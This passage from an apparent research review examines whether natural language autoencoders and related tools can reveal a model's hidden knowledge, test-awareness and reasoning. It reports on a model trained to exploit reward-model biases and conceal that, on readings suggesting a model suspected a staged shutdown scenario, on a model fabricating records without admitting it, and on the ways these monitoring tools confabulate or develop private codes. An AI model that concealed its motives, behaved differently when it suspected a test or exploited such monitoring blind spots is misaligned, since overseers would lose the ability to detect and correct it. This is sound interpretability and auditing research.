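To separate format from belief, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but come with good evidence of real use, and prompts that look natural but contain evidence of a test. The evidence is essential. A perfectly realistic test gives a model no grounds for suspicion, so a low count there would say nothing against the belief explanation. The four cases might look like this:

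| Case | Example | Readings if they follow format | Readings if they follow a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks artificial, is a test | A benchmark question with lettered options | Often mention a test | Often mention a test |
| Looks artificial, is real | A teacher pastes the same question and asks for help with a worksheet | Often mention a test | Seldom do so after the teacher's explanation |
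| Looks natural, is a test | A casual coding request, but one file shows that the project exists only to score AI agents | Seldom mention a test | Often do so after the model reads the file |
| Looks natural, is real | The same request with ordinary files | Seldom mention a test | Seldom mention a test |

Let *R* be the share of transcripts in which the readings show test-awareness, with *A* and *N* for artificial and natural appearance and *T* and *U* for a test and real use. The effects of appearance and purpose are then

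appearance = ½ [(*R*(*AT*) − *R*(*NT*)) + (*R*(*AU*) − *R*(*NU*))]

purpose = ½ [(*R*(*AT*) − *R*(*AU*)) + (*R*(*NT*) − *R*(*NU*))]

If the rates were 30%, 28%, 4% and 2%, in the order of the table, the appearance effect would be 26 points and the purpose effect 2, which would support the format explanation. Rates of 30%, 6%, 25% and 2% would give an appearance effect of 4.5 points and a purpose effect of 23.5.

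The real result would probably fall somewhere in between, which would still be consistent with the belief explanation, because format is itself evidence of a test. A person who found a sheet of lettered questions on their desk would reasonably suspect an exam. The useful comparison is therefore between readings from the same transcript, before and after the teacher's explanation or the scoring file appears. The experiment would also need a control for topic, such as a file about a test of some other program. If that file raised the count just as much, the readings would reflect mentions of testing rather than a conclusion about the model's own situation.

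Šekrst and Geld suggest an easier check that needs no new prompts and uses the editing method that produced the mouse rhyme. Researchers could change "designed to manipulate me" in the Kyle reading. If the reconstruction barely changes, the score doesn't support that clause, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it starts to treat Kyle as real.

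### When an indicator is enough

An auditor might reply that none of this matters much, because a reading could be useful evidence if it reliably appears when a model treats a situation as a test, just as smoke is evidence of fire without being a statement about fire. Šekrst and Geld allow something close to this for exploratory work, where they would accept readings with a published error rate and a clear separation between identifying and explaining clauses. For an audit, they want an experiment to confirm an explanation before it goes on the record.

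The reply works well when the purpose is to improve a test. If rewriting a test to be more realistic reduces mentions of testing in the readings, the rewrite has probably removed something that set the test apart from real use. Removing it is worthwhile whether the model believed it was being tested or only represented the test's format. The reply also works when an auditor has thousands of transcripts and needs to choose which to read first, since a wrong choice wastes only some time.

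Comparing tests with real use works less well when an auditor wants to know whether a good result is genuine. Anthropic found readings of test-awareness far more often on SWE-bench Verified than in ordinary chats, so the readings are a fair indicator of whether a transcript comes from that benchmark. But an auditor already knows which transcripts come from tests and needs to know in which of them the model suspected something. The comparison can't establish how well the readings indicate that.

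An indicator can also stop working once people optimise for it. If the readings mostly depend on format, developers could rewrite Kyle's emails until the readings no longer mentioned a test. They might then conclude that Opus 4.6 believed the company was real, even though the model could still have worked out from the plot that it wasn't.

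## Do the words come from the activation or from guesswork?

Whether a state in Opus 4.6 amounts to a belief matters only if the explanation describes that state. The verbaliser already contains information about what safety tests look like, so it could write a convincing sentence about one using very little from the activation.

### Three misleading readings of one transcript

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a company's server. In one folder the agent finds a note that reads "Auditors still need the March invoices, do not delete." It leaves the invoices alone and deletes some old videos. A researcher then applies an NLA to a token just after the note. Any of the three invented readings below would seem to show that the agent suspected a test.

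A verbaliser produces this explanation of an activation: "An email from the finance director threatens the assistant over the March invoices, which feels staged." The transcript contains no email, director or threat. The explanation matches the general subject, but the rest is confabulated, or made up. Anyone with the transcript can catch at least the part about the email.

The verbaliser's explanation "The note 'Auditors still need the March invoices' is a planted warning, to see whether an AI obeys" quotes the note accurately. But the verbaliser may have recovered the note's words from the activation and then inferred a purpose for the note, while the agent took it at face value. This is called text inversion. Comparing the explanation with the transcript would then make it look more trustworthy than it is, because the quotation is the only part a reader can check, and it is correct.

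Training could lead the verbaliser and reconstructor to develop a private code. For example, in the explanation "Safety evaluation context, file operation pending," the verbaliser might be using "safety evaluation" for any text that forbids something, because the reconstructor has learned to turn those words back into a prohibition. The reconstruction would be excellent, but other readers would take the words in their ordinary sense.

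### Checking claims against the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on general text, including passages about Korean history. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each reading into claims about the text, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged whether the text supported them. Broad claims were supported much more often than specific ones. According to *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of claims about a detail, such as a quotation.

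The false claims were usually on the right subject. For example, one reading included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean court records. The passage was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that source.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Deleting claims was less useful for telling true claims from false ones. Averaged over many texts, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the results within a single text were so noisy that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any particular claim.

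More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training for the Claude NLAs. For the small Qwen2.5-7B model, *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning.

All these results are about claims that a judge can check against the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they did not test claims about the model's thinking. Nobody can check "this feels like a constructed scenario" against Kyle's emails, because the emails are the same whether or not Opus 4.6 finds them suspicious.

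It is reasonable to apply the same rules of thumb here and place more trust in a broad claim about a test if it recurs over several tokens. But repetition is a weaker check in this case because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. If something about Kyle's story leads the verbaliser to guess "test" at one token, the verbaliser will probably make the same guess at the next. Repetition can help rule out random errors, but not a mistake that the verbaliser makes consistently.

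### Looking for private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by changing the wording of readings and measuring how much the reconstructor's FVE fell. It fell only a little when they paraphrased a reading, shuffled its bullet points or translated it into French, and the drop didn't grow over training. It fell much more when they summarised each reading in two or three sentences or rewrote it to remove contradictions, but both of those changes discard information, so a lower score was to be expected.

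This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact spelling, punctuation or word order, but weaker evidence against one that uses the ordinary meanings of words. A paraphrase might change "safety evaluation context" to "the setting of a safety test", and the reconstructor could still turn that into a prohibition.

Codes of the latter kind have appeared in small NLAs. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) generated stories and marketplace scenes by filling the slots of a template, so the true value of every slot was known. Dingeto then trained small NLAs on them in the standard way and measured, for each slot, how often the reconstruction depended on the value in the reading and how often that value was true. In all five runs, the reconstruction depended on the values in some slots far more often than those values were true, by 0.30 to 0.80, so the reconstructor was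 relying on false statements. One code occupied a slot whose value came later in the text than the activation, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

Dingeto confirmed that these were private codes with a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. For the coded slots, the rate at which reconstruction depended on the stated value fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. Reconstruction still depended on true claims, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse overall.

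Denamganaï ran a related test on two released NLAs, using each one's reconstructor to interpret the other's readings. The task was to tell a true account of a conversation from slightly altered versions. Qwen's reconstructor did no better than Gemma's on Qwen's readings. Gemma's reconstructor did 12.2 percentage points better than Qwen's on Gemma's readings when the true account kept its original wording, but 18 points worse when it was paraphrased, which Denamganaï can't explain. The Gemma pair may therefore share some conventions that other reconstructors can't interpret. But both NLAs did poorly at the task, so private conventions can't be the main reason for the poor results.

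In today's NLAs, confabulation looks like a much bigger problem than private codes. The codes are still worth testing for, since they appeared in all of Dingeto's standard runs and the usual score doesn't detect them.

### How much of a reading does the reconstruction use?

Deleting a claim changes a reading's length as well as its content. Dingeto used a cleaner edit on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, changing one specific claim to a false alternative and leaving everything else alone. The score for a reading *z* is

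*r* = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the real activation, and floor is the average similarity to activations from other texts. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. The importance of a claim *c* is the drop in score when it is flipped:

Δ(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* flipped)

Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if flipping it lowered the score by more than a threshold. For example, if the score fell from 0.84 to 0.80, the drop compared with the threshold would be 0.04.

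The readings scored 0.84 on average, well above chance. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The other claims may still be true, but the reconstruction would have been about as good if they were false. These figures are too low, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to single claims. In a control with a topic that Dingeto knew was in the activation, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%, which is still a small share, though this correction is very rough because the control used a different kind of edit.

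The reconstruction seems to rely on the gist. It survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Part of the reason is that the activation often doesn't contain the details. A linear probe recovered specific facts from it only about a third as accurately as the general topic. This may also explain why themes are more reliable than details in the Claude readings. If an activation contains a subject but few details, a verbaliser that has learned to write detailed explanations will have to invent them.

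Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims didn't help. Dingeto tried two training methods, and both raised their target score. But the verbaliser had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what counted as a claim. The separate flip test showed no improvement.

### What a monitor can learn from a reading

A reading with many false claims could still be useful if its true claims answered the question that matters for monitoring. Denamganaï's test with true and altered accounts measured whether readings were useful in this way. Each true account covered one aspect of a conversation, such as what the user asked for, and had up to eight altered versions, one of which might replace "trademark" with "copyright".

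Judges can sometimes spot the true account from its style alone, which is why the scale starts from each judge's result with a reading from a different conversation. For Qwen, the judge ranked the true account above a rival 61.5% of the time with the right reading and 56.3% with the wrong one. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right reading closed:

(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 0.12

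This is the 12% mentioned earlier.

When Denamganaï replaced Gemma's NLA with an activation oracle, the gain fell from about 25% to 19%. With the logit lens, a simple tool that treats an activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the most likely next tokens, the gain was at most 7%. So the weakness isn't unique to NLAs. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the oracle. It was asked only to "Describe this text", although its strength is answering specific questions, and it was reading a layer it hadn't been trained on.

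Those accounts were all about the conversation, but in another experiment Denamganaï tested a claim about the model's own processing, namely whether a hint had caused its answer. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions preceded by a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint made the model switch to D. In matched cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given without it. The two kinds of transcript look alike, and only a separate run without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

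A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly tell them apart, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. The readings were nearly useless for this. None of the 465 readings for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no judge that used the readings gained more than 8%. Denamganaï looked at only one token position, so readings from other positions might have done better. Still, this is one of the few tests of NLAs on a claim about processing where the answer is known, and the readings left out information that was in the activation.

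### Do readings add anything to the text?

A verbaliser can get an answer right using no information about the target beyond its input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with a control that removed the activations. They studied two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle does.

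In a typical question from earlier research, the target processes a text about the United States and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues compared each method with the same underlying model given only the text and the question. These are the average scores over six types of question:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
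| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average, so high scores on these questions are not evidence that a verbaliser has obtained any information about the target's internals.

Li and colleagues then showed that text inversion could explain LIT's results. They trained a separate model to recover the text from the activations and had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. This two-step method matched or beat LIT on four of the six types of question. However, the recovery model had activations from every token. Recovery was much less complete from a single activation, which is all a standard NLA receives.

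They also tested whether a verbaliser adds information from its own training to its answers. They invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained a target model on their biographies. Verbalisers that hadn't been trained on the biographies scored zero on every attribute. The researchers then trained the verbaliser, rather than the target, on the biographies. A faithful verbaliser should then have had nothing to report, but LIT gave the answer from the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none can have come from the target.

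A sceptic suspects that the readings about Kyle arise in much the same way as those in the reversed experiment. There, the target's input contains a name, which leaves a trace in the activation, and the verbaliser identifies the name and adds information from its own training. With Kyle, the trace would be of an affair and a shutdown, and the verbaliser would add that such stories are usually tests. Opus 4.6 and its verbaliser start from nearly the same model and so have nearly the same knowledge, which means the readings can't show which of them linked the story to testing.

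These experiments used small models and older methods, so they don't show how often this happens in an NLA. Some evidence about NLAs points the same way. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes readings from open-weight models as mostly about surface features of the text, and the Claude readings as much better. According to Denamganaï's summary, Anurin (2026) attributes much of the reconstruction quality in released NLAs to common-sense summaries of the prompt.

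Bazzani and Mossing found clear copying by a verbaliser that was given activations from 12 consecutive tokens. The longest passage its readings shared with the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any reading, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. A verbaliser that only repeats the most recent tokens can therefore achieve much of the full NLA's score.

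### Rewarding true claims

The 50 final rounds in which Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 grade readings, described earlier, were an attempt to reduce confabulation directly. The judge gave each reading a score *s* from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the training program added this to the usual reward:

0.0213 × (*s* − 5) / 4

A score of 9 therefore adds 0.0213 and a score of 1 subtracts the same amount. These amounts are small, but so are the differences in reconstruction reward between competing readings. The researchers chose the constant so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward.

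This made claims about the text more accurate, but the extra phase had to be short. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA confidently placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge throughout produced "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but much less informative. When the researchers used the judge for only 50 rounds, its vagueness rating rose from 3.2 to 3.6.

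Factuality training also reduced the NLA's steering sensitivity, a more worrying side effect for anyone looking for unspoken suspicions. Bazzani and Mossing measure this sensitivity by adding a vector for some concept to Qwen's activations while it reads an unrelated document, then checking whether the verbaliser's explanation mentions the concept. Since the concept is absent from the document, the verbaliser can report it only by following the activation. A likely reason for the drop is that the judge treats anything that doesn't fit the text as an error, so the verbaliser learns to leave it out. It might leave out an unstated suspicion for the same reason, since that could also be in the activation but not in the text.

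The grading instructions may add to the problem. They neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, but they reserve the lowest score for readings that are "mostly invented, wrong, or uncheckable", so a reading mainly about the model's suspicions could still score badly. Readings in this study were also limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence about the model's suspicions left less room for checkable claims that could earn credit.

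Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. RECAP trains the target together with simple classifiers so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the synthetic scenarios, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, the verbaliser was right only 44% to 46% of the time, up from nearly zero. RECAP also lets a probe check the verbaliser. When Dingeto had an adversary insert false claims into readings while keeping their scores high, the probe still separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP. But the method needs correct labels for any fact it makes readable, and nobody has such labels for a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

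### Controls to ask for

The most useful control for the Opus 4.6 findings would be a describer that has the text but no activation. It should be a copy of the same model, because a weaker one might miss clues that the verbaliser could recognise. At each sampled token, it would receive the transcript up to that point and describe what a model might be thinking, in the same format as an NLA reading. The grader would mark both sets of descriptions without knowing which was which.

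If the describer mentioned a test in only 5% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts, the activation would probably be contributing something to the NLA's 26%. If it did so in 25%, the NLA's readings would have added nothing to an informed guess from the text. Opus 4.6 could still have suspected a test in that case, because a scenario that looks staged to the describer may well look staged to Opus 4.6 too.

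Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of how informative readings are, so those tests can't show whether readings come from the activation or from guesswork. Studies that compare NLAs with the text alone have had mixed results. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In Bazzani and Mossing's own tests, Qwen3-8B could usually identify an essay writer's native language more accurately from readings than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so the result of the comparison depends heavily on which model reads the text.

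A stricter control, as Denamganaï suggests, keeps the text fixed and changes the model's internal state. A describer that sees only the text couldn't tell the two versions apart, so any consistent difference between the readings would have to come from the activations. The steering check on Opus 4.6 came close to this, but the steered model wrote new responses, so the text could change too. Researchers could instead run one finished Kyle transcript through the model with and without the steering vector. Even if the readings differed, the verbaliser might be describing the vector rather than a belief.

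Another check is to give the verbaliser an average activation, or one from an unrelated text, and measure how often it mentions tests by default. To detect private codes, a separately trained reconstructor is better than a paraphrase. To find out whether a reading reflects the target's knowledge or the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues recommend using cases where the two would answer differently from the same text. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when given the activation, the activation probably supplied some of the information.

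## Can the tools recover hidden knowledge and reasoning when the answer is known?

Nobody knows for certain whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test in any given run, so even a good control can't show whether a reading about Kyle is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a secret in a model, or by studying behaviour whose cause they can establish through experiments. They can then check a tool's output against a known answer.

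### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and an investigator who doesn't know the flaw tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research at Anthropic. It had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford University study that supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training gave the model its flaw, which was to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

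The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it established that Haiku knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models; noticing a habit, such as the chocolate, wasn't enough. The auditor could always talk to Haiku, and in some conditions it could also search the training data or use a sparse autoencoder or an NLA. Neither the autoencoder nor the NLA had been trained on the invented documents.

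Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, then found readings that described this as an instance of "known reward model biases". These readings were most common at the token that opens the model's turn.

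The NLA started as a copy of the flawed Haiku, so the verbaliser's parameters already contained the Oxford study, and the verbaliser may have added some of that knowledge to the readings. This matters little to an auditor looking for a planted secret, because a secret in the copy is also in the original. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a suspicion about Kyle, because Opus 4.6 would have had to form it during one particular run.

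The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor using one would not have learned the motive behind the biases. The NLA that produced the readings about Kyle also reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through. That layer evidently has some readable information about tests, but another might have more or produce different readings.

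Plain text search did just as well in one condition. When auditors could search only the general text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, they often typed in "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA didn't help them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction. Auditors who could also search the data from later training did worse. They assumed the misbehaviour came from that data and looked mainly there. The NLA did raise these auditors' success rate.

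The NLA was therefore most useful when the incriminating documents were unavailable or the auditor was looking in the wrong place. Real audits may often be like that, since the data behind a flaw can be extremely rare, or the flaw may not come from any specific data.

Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA helped auditors connect a habit to its motive but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

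At a success rate of 12% to 15%, about six audits in seven still failed. The researchers had also changed an earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable, because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it probably favoured a tool that can put a motive into words. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

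### The replies in Russian

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a real fault in the early version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to an English message. They examined five such transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the eventual language appeared in the readings well before the model used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

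The readings suggested that the model was fixated on what the user's native language "really" was. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples.

The result is good, but the NLA may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. The study was published after both models' training data ends, so neither could have learned the answer from it. Opus 4.1 had the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did in six of ten. The researchers repeated the test on three other case studies from the NLA paper, including the rhyming couplet and the rigged calculator, and the right cause was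 among the first three guesses at least 80% of the time.

Early mentions of Russian would help narrow down a list of guesses. But if a capable model can usually suggest the right cause from a description of the behaviour, a tool is more valuable for choosing between explanations than for coming up with them. This applies especially to test-awareness, which auditors suspect before they look at any readings.

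### Secret words and broad traits

A simpler check uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 such versions of each of four open-weight models. They gave each version and the original model the same neutral prompts, then had the released NLA describe the difference between their activations. Subtracting the activations removes much of what the two models have in common, so the secret should stand out.

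The readings named the secret word for most versions, most often at tokens before the user's message, so the secret was readable before the model had generated anything. The researchers also counted how often each word appeared in readings of versions with a different secret. "Book" appeared everywhere, and "song" did to a lesser extent, so hits on those two words are nearly meaningless. Most of the other words appeared mainly in readings of the version whose secret they were.

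Further training with a bonus for naming the secret improved results much more for Qwen2.5-7B than for Gemma 3 12B. On model versions that the NLA had not trained on, the share of readings that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

Broad traits were harder to recover than single words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the tools on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful material (risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports). Such training can make a model misbehave much more widely. An AI agent used each tool's output to work out what the training had changed, and its conclusions were graded from 1 to 5. The average was 2.67 with NLA readings, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method that combines several simpler tools. An agent that could only chat with the models scored 1.80. The NLA readings tended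 to open with labels such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent mistook these for the main finding because they appeared almost every time.

Planted secrets are relatively easy to find because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, an auditor can look at the token that opens the model's reply and flag any concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. A mention of a test in the Kyle transcript would stand out in the same way, but it would be weaker evidence than a correct secret word, because a language model could guess from the story that it was a test.

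### Knowledge the model can't report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that nobody had planted. A language model predicts text better if it can infer a blogger's approximate age, when a book was written or an essay writer's first language, but chat training probably doesn't teach it to report these things. The researchers collected about 900 blog posts, 1,000 book excerpts from 1700 to 1920 and 850 English essays by people with nine different first languages, and removed any texts that gave the answer away.

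They then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or NLA readings of several activations from that text. It was more accurate with the readings for almost every wording. This is good evidence that readings can contain knowledge the model has but can't state when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 does much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a more capable model wouldn't need the readings for these facts.

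Another of their tests comes closer to detecting an unspoken suspicion. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases where it reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. A judge then checked readings from the fabricated text for signs that Qwen knew it was being untruthful, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge flagged only about 1% of readings from transcripts with no fabrication, so the flags weren't just noise.

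The researchers know that Qwen invented the records in these cases, but not whether it recognised them as invented. "Mock" might describe how the records look, since made-up entries often resemble placeholders. The phrase "constructed scenario" is ambiguous in much the same way. Results on this test also varied so much between NLAs trained with the same recipe that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare designs.

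### Maths problems without written working

To test whether the tools can follow a line of reasoning, rather than just find a word or a fact, one group of researchers gave open-weight models about 900 competition problems. They asked for the answer immediately, so any working had to take place in the activations. They showed each model ten examples and stated each problem five times, which improved accuracy slightly. The researchers then applied the released NLAs at the last token before the answer, and AI graders searched the readings for methods, intermediate values and mistakes.

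The readings for Qwen2.5-7B were close to useless. The other two models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right and 78 wrong. The table gives the share of readings that fit each description.

| Content of the reading | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
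| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at thinking that could have led to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Looks like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best readings came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But a verbaliser that inferred the problem could produce all of this by solving it itself, regardless of what Gemma had done.

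Two further results make this a serious possibility. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation readings from the problem statements alone. The best of ten imitations let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real reading did, although a single imitation usually didn't. They also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. When given activations from the problem text, the oracle reliably wrote convincing reasoning that led to the right answer. It did so apparently just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so in those cases the oracle probably produced the reasoning itself.

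Wrong answers are a better test, because a verbaliser that solved the problem itself would be unlikely to describe the model's particular mistake. Only 6% of the readings before Gemma's 78 wrong answers contained hints of a mistake that might explain the answer, and none were convincing. Across all 763 of its wrong answers in the full set, the graders found two convincing cases.

One of these concerned the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63. Gemma answered 561. According to the reading, the problem was about Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest of these is 561. The researchers edited the reading to describe powers of two, turned the edit into a steering vector and added it to Gemma's activation. Gemma then answered 6.

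A control experiment undermines this evidence that the reading had identified the mistake. The researchers picked 65 of the most promising wrong answers and steered Gemma with a vector from the edited reading for each problem. This corrected 11 answers, while using a vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. On problems like these, almost any change to the activation seems to have some chance of producing the right answer. Claude Opus 4.7 also guessed the Carmichael mistake easily without seeing the reading.

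The same control would be useful for the steering experiments on Opus 4.6. In the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their vector with a random one. A random vector is a fairly weak control because it may not point towards anything the model uses. A vector from an unrelated edit to a reading would be a stronger control.

The released NLAs may also be too imprecise to track reasoning. The researchers took a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys and varied the price per can. For all three models, the average direction of the activations across these versions was closer to the real activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. The NLA's error was therefore larger than the difference a new price made. Gemma's NLA captured some of that difference, while Qwen's seemed to capture none of it.

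### Predicting what an edit will do

The maths problems left the researchers to judge from a reading whether a mistake explained an answer. Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter standard, asking whether a tool helps someone predict how a model's behaviour will change when its prompt changes. They had an AI agent find unexpected behaviour in open-weight models, mostly in response to real users' prompts, and then edit the prompts to find out what caused it. For each edit, they sampled 30 responses before and 30 after, and calculated

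effect = | rate of the behaviour before − rate after |

An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its effect was at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if its effect was at most 15. For example, renaming the inputs of the random-number function had an effect of 83 points, so it counted as changing the behaviour.

A second agent then saw the original transcript and a description of the edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. It worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. These are the AUCs for 1,294 edits with Gemma 3 27B as the model under study:

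| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and the NLA made Gemini's much worse. The tools also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, or after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings.

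The agents did take the tools' output into account. NLA readings led Opus 4.8 to change its prediction on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, mostly towards predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. When the readings showed no cause, it seems to have taken that as evidence that there wasn't one.

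In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default value for a different tool. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour, as the agent had correctly predicted from the transcript alone. With the readings, the agent got this wrong. They were full of phrases about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter.

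Readings did help in other cases. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The readings repeatedly contained that explanation but nothing about the unusual code around it. The agent correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would give the same explanation for the snippet alone.

In this study, readings stated a cause for 3 of 479 edits, which is the 0.6% mentioned earlier. Checking the readings at every token, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. But the agent could already get nearly all of that information from the transcript, and adding the clues to its predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001.

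### Whether a hint caused the answer

Bazzani and Mossing tested for one kind of cause. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, but in the last it marked a wrong one. When Qwen chose that wrong option, they removed the square and asked again. Sometimes Qwen had chosen the option only because of the square, and sometimes it gave the same wrong answer without it. They collected 438 cases of each kind, and a judge used a reading at the last square to try to tell the two kinds apart.

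Scores on this test rose during the first 100 rounds of NLA training and then stopped improving, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test, but the only question was whether the squares marked correct answers. That is a fact about the text, and their readings became more informative about such facts as training went on.

One possible explanation is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing consider this plausible, partly because of the results on prompt edits. But Denamganaï's earlier experiment, which used a professor's opinion as the hint, shows that an activation can contain information about a cause that is missing from the reading. The models and hints were different, so this finding may not apply to Qwen3-8B.

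### When more training makes readings less useful

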